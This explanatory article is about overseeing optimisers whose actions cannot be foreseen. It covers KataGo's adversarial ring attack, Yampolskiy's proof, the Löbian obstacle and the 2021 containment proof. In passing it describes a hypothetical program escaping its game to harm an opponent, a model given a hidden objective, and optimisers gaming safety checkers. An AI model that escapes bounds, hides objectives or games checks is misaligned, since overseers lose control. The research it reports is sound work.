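# Oversight of powerful optimisers whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted in advance

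## What optimisers are and why their behaviour is hard to foresee

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or outputs for those that score highest on some measure, called its objective. Route planners and chess programs are optimisers. In a looser sense, so are the AI systems that now write software and run experiments for hours at a time. People build optimisers to find answers they don't already have, which makes it harder to take responsibility for what the systems do. Oversight is the work of meeting that responsibility. It consists of checking a system before use, watching it during use, being able to stop or correct it, and investigating what it did.

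A program that plans delivery routes is a small example of an optimiser whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits ten addresses and returns. The addresses can be visited in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. The program's objective is a short drive, so it adds up the eleven legs of each possible route and keeps the route with the smallest total. The designer wrote every line of the program and knows its purpose. Before running it, the designer can guarantee that the chosen route will include each address once and that no other ordering will be shorter. But nobody can say which street the van will turn into first without doing the search, by machine or by hand.

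The planner is an optimiser in the standard mathematical sense, which the IUPAC Gold Book, a chemistry reference dictionary, defines under *optimization* as making a function as large or as small as possible by systematically choosing values from an allowed set. The term is harder to apply to systems whose internal workings are harder to read. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it runs an internal search guided by an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does no searching, whereas the person who designed it is one. Other definitions are based on behaviour, and count a system as an optimiser if it reaches the same small set of states from many starting points, even when it is disturbed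 along the way. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define". For oversight, the exact definition probably matters less than the search, because search produces answers that nobody had beforehand.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The most obvious difficulty is the number of possible answers. A computer can check every route through ten stops in seconds. Twenty stops have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. Practical planners therefore take shortcuts, and many settle for a good route without proving that it is the best. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) extends the point to agents, meaning AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's search covers only the sequences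 of actions it can reach, which depend partly on tool failures and memory limits. So even someone who knew the objective perfectly and had worked out the ideal answer could guess wrong about what the system will do. Where the system also searches far better than any person, a further argument is that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one.

The delivery planner has an objective that anyone can read in its code, but most modern AI does not. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, developers set up a network of simple processing units, and a training algorithm strengthens or weakens the connections between them when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering because the model learns the task from data, without anyone writing out instructions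 for it.

A model may learn something different from what its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a developer who rewards an agent for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the developer cannot tell from even a perfect training record which one the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door, go just as competently to a red object, or get lost. The thought experiment shows that this ambiguity is possible, but not how often it arises in practice.

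An optimiser's behaviour is also hard to foresee when its designers cannot list every situation it might meet. The rules of chess limit the positions a chess program can face, but no designer can list everything a delivery van might meet on the road, such as a closed bridge. An agent with a web browser is harder still to predict, because some of what it reads may come from people who want to misdirect it, for example with hidden instructions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put defences against such instructions among the urgent priorities in a research agenda that contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in Singapore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, partly because the tests leave out much of what real tasks involve.

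The three difficulties are separate, but they often occur together, as in the maze, where an unfamiliar room reveals a mistaken lesson. A hand-written chess program has learned nothing and meets no surprises on the board, yet its search is too large for anyone to follow. Image classifiers can surprise their makers because their behaviour is learned, even though, according to Hubinger and colleagues, they generally do no optimisation of their own. A thermostat neither searches nor learns, but it will leave a house cold if someone puts a hot lamp underneath it.

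An optimiser can be hard to predict without being random. Given the same addresses, the delivery planner returns the same route every time, yet its designer could not have named that route beforehand. Language models do involve some chance, because they usually choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, and this is one reason they can give different answers to identical requests. A developer can turn off the random draw, which makes the model more repeatable and helps anyone trying to reconstruct what it did, but the usual way to find out what it will do with a new request is still to run it. The effects of chance also average out over many trials. Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but about a sixth of the throws in a long series will be sixes. A wrongly learned objective instead produces the same error repeatedly, so the agent that learned to seek red would keep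 going wrong wherever the doors were blue and the furniture was red.

### What an overseer might foresee

"Unpredictable" can mean several things, because there are several things one might want to predict.

Action prediction is knowing in advance each thing a system will do. For example, a user can predict a washing machine's actions because the manual lists the wash, rinse and spin in order. Outcome prediction is knowing the result a system will bring about, but not the steps it will take. For example, a taxi passenger can be confident of reaching the hotel without knowing which streets the driver will take.

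A frequency forecast is an estimate of how often a kind of behaviour will occur over many uses. For example, a motor insurer can predict roughly how many customers will crash this year, but not which ones. A bound is a limit that a system will not exceed, whatever it does. A parent who gives a teenager a prepaid card with £50 on it knows the most the teenager can spend with the card, even without knowing what they will buy.

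All four are useful at the delivery depot. A customer who asks which street the van will be in at noon wants an action prediction. The manager makes an outcome prediction by promising that all ten parcels will arrive today, and a frequency forecast by budgeting for a late van one day in twenty. A limiter that holds the van to 60 miles an hour under its own power provides a bound, which also covers routes the planner has not yet produced.

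Action prediction is the most demanding of these. Anyone who could predict an optimiser's actions and knew its surroundings could work out the rest. Each of the others leaves something out. The taxi passenger can be confident of reaching the hotel without knowing how fast the driver will go. The insurer's estimate depends on next year's roads resembling last year's, and it doesn't help predict what any single customer will do. The card limit is only as reliable as the bank's system for declining payments, and it still lets the cardholder spend £50 on fireworks.

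### Oversight before, during and after use

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute also expects the foundations of current oversight to erode. An audit is a structured investigation of a system, usually by people who did not build it, to find out what it does and why. Setting permissions also belongs to the period before use. Bengio and colleagues' principles for managing agents include "least privilege", the old computer-security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They also include interruptibility, which matters while the agent is running, and auditability, without which investigators may have very little evidence to examine.

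Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, but what this oversight should consist of is less settled. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They say it has two essential parts, monitoring and intervening, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

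Their hospital example shows how oversight can be divided among people in different roles. Only the radiologist deals with single outputs as they appear, correcting an error in an AI-written report on one patient in time to affect that patient's care. A system designer watches performance across many patients over days or weeks, retrains the system if it drifts, and may never need to judge any one scan. A compliance officer, reading patient reports, can order retraining whether or not the designer had planned it.

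Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is going wrong and have the power to change it. Giving a person responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control, and arguably leaves everyone worse off than admitting that nobody is in charge. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparing behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The overseer therefore needs some prior idea of what acceptable behaviour looks like, even if they have no idea what the system will do next.

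### Language models and agents

Many of the hardest cases for oversight involve language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, the training algorithm adjusts the network's connections so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

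The training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of the network for those that score well. It is much less clear whether the resulting model is also one, in the strict sense that Hubinger and colleagues use. In 2019 they described the conditions under which training produces such a model as very poorly understood. But recent models do something that at least resembles search, and some of it is visible in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In this text, they break a problem into parts and compare alternatives.

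A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work in a loop, where it takes a step, receives the result and takes another. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes agents that can inspect files, run commands and create or change documents by themselves, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on. The paper's data come from Codex, an agent made by OpenAI. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

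How much of that work agents can finish depends a good deal on the kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A time horizon is a kind of frequency forecast, and about half the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

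Agents do less well on work whose quality cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, although METR's ratings for the newest models on such tasks had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

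OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Yet in November the company said that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The two claims seem inconsistent, probably partly because the first covers "well-defined" tasks, which make up rather little of what people do at work.

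An agent with a week-long task may run thousands of commands that no one has read beforehand, in an environment that changes as it works. People have to decide whether to release it and with what permissions, watch it and know when to stop it, and find out how it caused any damage. These jobs may need different kinds of prediction: the agent's every action, the outcome, how often some failure will occur, or a limit on what the agent can do.

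## Chess and Go programs whose wins can be foreseen but not their moves

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him after eight or ten hours of play. It judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and adjusted the weights as it gained experience. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program needed only the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features whose proper weights he did not know.

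Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw such programs as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that a learning program's tactics "may be quite unforeseen". He accepted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

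Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints a passage in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

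Samuel and Wiener were mostly talking about different things. Samuel had supplied his program's objective, as he said, but Wiener was right that this did not let Samuel foresee its moves. Samuel's answer is weaker for systems that learn their objectives in training. Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, and faulted him for underestimating in 1952 what computers would be able to do.

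### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same problem when he tried to write about a character of superhuman intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account, in which the editor John Campbell turned the story down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a brilliant strategist but cannot write a strategy better than any the author can think of.

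Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on risks from advanced AI, wrote most of the AI entries on the reference site Arbital. One of them, *Vinge's Principle*, states as a general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so to build a machine that could, they had to give up predicting its exact moves.

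As a chess program gets stronger, its makers become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, and he distinguishes it from ordinary ignorance with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves in that position. The opponent's predictions of the next move are therefore the same for both programs, yet the opponent should expect to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that the opponent gave a 2% chance, it has probably found something better than the move the opponent thought best, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

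Yudkowsky also uses the wider term "cognitive uncontainability" for agents whose possible strategies people cannot all think of in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form, in which people would not recognise the winning strategy even if shown it. An eleventh-century householder could see the point of cooling a room with river water, but would lack the physics to see the point of a sketch of an air conditioner. A system that searches where people cannot, as the delivery planner does, can surprise them without being cleverer overall. Tic-tac-toe is so small a game that even a superintelligent player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

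### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
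3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The weak step in the proof is from making the same decisions to being equally smart, because the proof doesn't limit how the person arrives at the predictions. A reader commenting on Arbital pointed out that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The prediction would be correct, but few people would call the person as good at chess as Deep Blue. The proof therefore needs to require that the person predict about as fast as the system decides. With that limit, the argument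 works fairly well for board games, where playing well consists only of choosing moves.

A copy of the program causes a different problem for the proof. Someone running Deep Blue's software on a second machine could predict each move before the original played it, even without knowing the rules of chess, provided that the two machines searched equally far and drew the same random numbers. If the second machine counts as part of the predictor, the predictor is as good as Deep Blue, and there is no contradiction, because the definition only compares a superintelligence with people. If it doesn't count, the proof shows only that people cannot make these predictions in their heads.

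Copies are less useful for predicting behaviour outside games. A copy of an agent that browses the web will predict what the original does next week only if someone can give it the web pages the original will see. Running a copy also carries some of the same risks as running the original, unless the copy is isolated.

The word "consistently" also limits Yampolskiy's claim. When the strongest chess program is in check and has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict what it will play. Yampolskiy's conclusion would still be true if a person could predict 99 of every 100 moves, although the move they missed might be the one that wins the game.

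Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, but concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof does not establish this, because it rules out only complete prediction of actions, not outcome predictions, frequency forecasts or bounds. For example, a chess server that rejects illegal moves bounds every program that plays there, including programs nobody has written yet. This bound covers only what passes through the server, whereas Arbital's hypothetical tic-tac-toe program acts outside the game by turning its transistors into a radio, getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. Whether anyone could prove that a program will respect such a bound is partly a question of computability, which the 2021 proof about containing a superintelligence addresses.

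Yampolskiy quotes two writers who make these other kinds of prediction. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could still use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, which is a bound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligences to reshape the world to fit their values, so anyone who knew those values could say roughly what the world would look like. This is an outcome prediction, but it is of little use to people who don't know the values.

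### Forecasting the result from ratings

Chess players have a formula for forecasting results without forecasting moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past games. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Suppose a program rated 3,600 plays a grandmaster rated 2,800. The difference Rb − Ra is −800, and dividing by 400 gives −2. Ten to the power of −2 is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games the grandmaster should expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91, and equal ratings give 0.5. Over many games this is a frequency forecast, and for the next game it supports a confident outcome prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to the position on the board.

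Predicting the winner requires an up-to-date rating of the program's strength. Before the Go champion Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, in Seoul in March 2016, he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, in a position where professionals would normally have played closer to the edge. One commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He lost the match 4–1, winning only the fourth game, with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a similarly low probability.

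Go players have since learned to read a program's surprises much as Yudkowsky suggests. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that he lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move. He won the second by closing off much of the board early and protecting his lead, and he won the third too. 羊城晚报 noted that when the program starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) treated the result as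 a milestone, but it tells us little about even games, since the handicap was large and KataGo's thinking time was short.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo began to suffer much more troubling defeats in 2022, starting with an opponent that even amateurs could beat. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that with 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

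KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant to beat KataGo, by having it play frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. This rewarded any play that beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go. The adversary started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to guess KataGo's replies. Access to a copy of its opponent therefore let a weaker player anticipate a stronger one's moves, which Vinge's principle seems to rule out.

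The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. It won 99.9% of its games. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing prematurely, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary, which exposed a worse flaw. In Go, a group of stones is captured when no empty points are left next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into joining its stones in a large ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

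The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's. But amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo would beat those amateurs almost every time. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because ratings rank players in a single order, and here each player beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A forecast based on KataGo's record was badly wrong for an opponent that had searched for its weaknesses, although it was sound for opponents like those KataGo had already met.

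People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a professional would normally be sure to beat anyone. Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 broadcast that people can now beat the best programs by playing as if they were stupid, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known this then. His claim about AlphaGo can't be checked from his account, but the general method fits what Pelrine did.

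KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence at greater length and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

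In the table, the results for the 2022 and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Version of KataGo, or program based on it | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no special defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, no special defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
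| December 2023, with more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
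| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences forced attackers to use more computing power, and the newly trained attacker in the nine-round experiment hardly ever won once the defender searched far enough. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But even at ten million visits, when a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the original attack won most of its games.

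Each defence worked against familiar attacks but failed against variations that a person could handle just as easily. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The transformer also lost, which suggests that the network's design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much.

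*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a related gap in Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to calculate the perfect move in every position. Programs trained in the same general way as KataGo played very well but not perfectly. The experiment involved no attacker, so it does not show that anyone could exploit the mistakes, but it suggests that a strong average record can hide rare failures in other games too. KataGo's training project announced a much stronger network in April 2026. It is not known whether a newly trained adversary could beat it, but the record of the past four years of repairs makes it unwise to assume that none could.

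### Knowing what a system is trying to do

Being able to predict the outcome is reassuring only if the outcome is good. This is easy to forget with a chess program, because everyone knows its objective and no one minds if it wins. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose control program maximises production. Its owner can confidently predict high output, but may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles. In another of his examples, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival. If an objective is wrong, a better optimiser makes the bad outcome more certain. Wiener advised that people who cannot interfere in time "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

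In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that safety engineers must verify what a system is trying to do if it acts in many domains, because they cannot verify that its behaviour will be safe in every situation. A toaster's designer can picture a slice of bread going in and work out what the heating element will do to it, but Deep Blue's designers could not check its moves this way because they did not know what the moves would be.

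Arbital suggests that if one short description, such as "its opponents keep getting checkmated", fits the consequences of everything an agent has done, an observer can tentatively treat that consequence as the agent's goal and expect more of the same. But several descriptions may fit, as they did in the maze with red doors.

KataGo complicates Bostrom and Yudkowsky's conclusion. Its objective is not in doubt, yet it lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Verifying a system's objective does not show how reliably the system will achieve it, so an overseer who needs the system to succeed, for example in landing an aircraft, needs evidence of its reliability as well as its objective.

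### Approving a successor

The problem gets harder when one AI system designs another or rewrites its own code. If the new system will be smarter, the old one must decide whether to approve it without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky calls reasoning under this constraint Vingean reflection. The old system cannot go through the new one's actions one at a time, so it has to reason about all of them together, with a statement such as "for every action *b*, if the new system takes *b*, then *b* is safe". Similarly, people hiring an accountant cannot approve next year's payments in advance, but they can insist that every payment have two signatures.

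In Arbital's terms, the successor's actions appear only "inside quantifiers", in phrases such as "for every action". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff hope that people may predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design", even if they cannot predict its actions.

A formal version runs into Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose the old system reasons from a set of axioms, T, and is designing a successor that will act only after proving from T that the action is safe. To approve this design, the old system must prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. The old system would therefore have to prove the safety of the successor's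 actions one by one, which the design was meant to avoid. It can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

Deep Blue's programmers worked without a proof of this kind. They had designed how it searched and scored positions, so they had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning. The developers of a language model have no such description of what training has produced, so researchers have deliberately given a model a hidden objective to test whether investigators can find it.

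## The 2021 proof that no program can contain every superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagined experts who hold a superintelligence in perfect isolation while deciding whether to release it. They proved that no program can make that decision correctly in every case. The claim was widely reported, and it builds on a 1936 result that limits what any program can work out about other programs. The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the title suggests.

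### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds up a shopping bill soon stops, whereas one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never will. The halting problem is to write a single program that, given any program and any input, always finishes and correctly determines whether that program would stop on that input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

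Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a program and called it Halts. They could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if Halts predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time.

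### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on it. Containing R requires a checker, Harm(R, D), which determines whether running R on D would harm people. It also requires a controller, which blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The checker cannot exist, because anyone who had it could solve the halting problem:

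1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. Pick any program T and any input I, and ask whether T would halt on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then do something that harms people.
4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches its second instruction and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far, and nobody comes to harm.
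5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
6. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm, because the checker only has to decide whether it would cause harm. The proof also doesn't need a full definition of harm, just one action that is clearly harmful.

It is easier to show that a program is harmful than that it is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) points out that anyone who watches a harmful program for long enough will see it do harm, but no amount of watching can clear a program that has behaved well so far. One example is a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but whether the safe stays shut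 depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been verified up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost anything a program might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not its text. A computer can check whether any program contains the word "delete", but it cannot determine, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a file.

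Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. This inference seems weak, because people rarely judge a system's ability by analysing its code. Chess players, for example, rate programs by their results.

### What the proof leaves possible

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

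Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, depending on its input from the world. Under that assumption, the halting problem can arise even for one particular program. An interpreter, for example, is a single program that runs whatever code it is given, and no checker can determine for every piece of code whether the interpreter will end up doing harm. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary code. That may be possible, but much of the usefulness of today's agents comes from writing and running code in general-purpose languages. For such agents, CSER's answer helps only if something else limits what the code can do.

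Alfonseca and colleagues use a stricter definition of containment than the ordinary one. They call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A box that never opens would contain the machine in the ordinary sense, though it would make the machine useless. It fails their test because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and no harmful one. It still allows a checker that approves only what it can prove safe and returns "don't know" for the rest.

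Such checkers are already in everyday use. The core of the Linux operating system accepts small add-on programs called eBPF programs only if a built-in checker can prove them safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every cautious checker of this kind fails to approve infinitely many safe programs, and shows how to write one that is only slightly longer than the checker. This program runs the checker on itself, then does harm if approved and nothing otherwise. A checker that never approves a harmful program can't approve this one, so the program does nothing and is therefore safe.

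Most programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language and settled the safety of 98.2% of them with methods that never gave a wrong verdict. Among random programs 24 instructions long, a test of only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none. These figures may be too encouraging for AI-written code. An unsafe random program passes a checker only by accident, whereas an optimiser rewarded for the checker's approval will search for any code that passes, much as the adversary searched for KataGo's weaknesses.

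The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. If a program may run for only 1,000 steps, a checker can run it in isolation for 1,000 steps and observe the result. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can again run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Memory limits help even less in practice. Every real computer has a finite number of possible states, which a checker could in principle go through one by one, but 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

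### Machines designed to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems and instead build systems that always halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs to determine whether the network ever gives an unacceptable output, though for any realistic L this would take far too long. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation and limits the outputs without anyone having to predict them. A judge program inspects each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply.

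The bound covers one output at a time, but an agent works in a loop that may never end. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. It suggests allowing only about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine each one. Developers would also have to limit the inputs, because a program that halts on every input may still do harm on one of infinitely many possible inputs.

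Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system safe. It makes the question of safety answerable in principle, so "resolve" in their title somewhat overstates the result. Judging whether an output is acceptable is the harder part. The method assumes that a program can do this from the output, but an instruction to send a certain email might be fine or disastrous depending on who reads it.

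### Checking what a system does to the world

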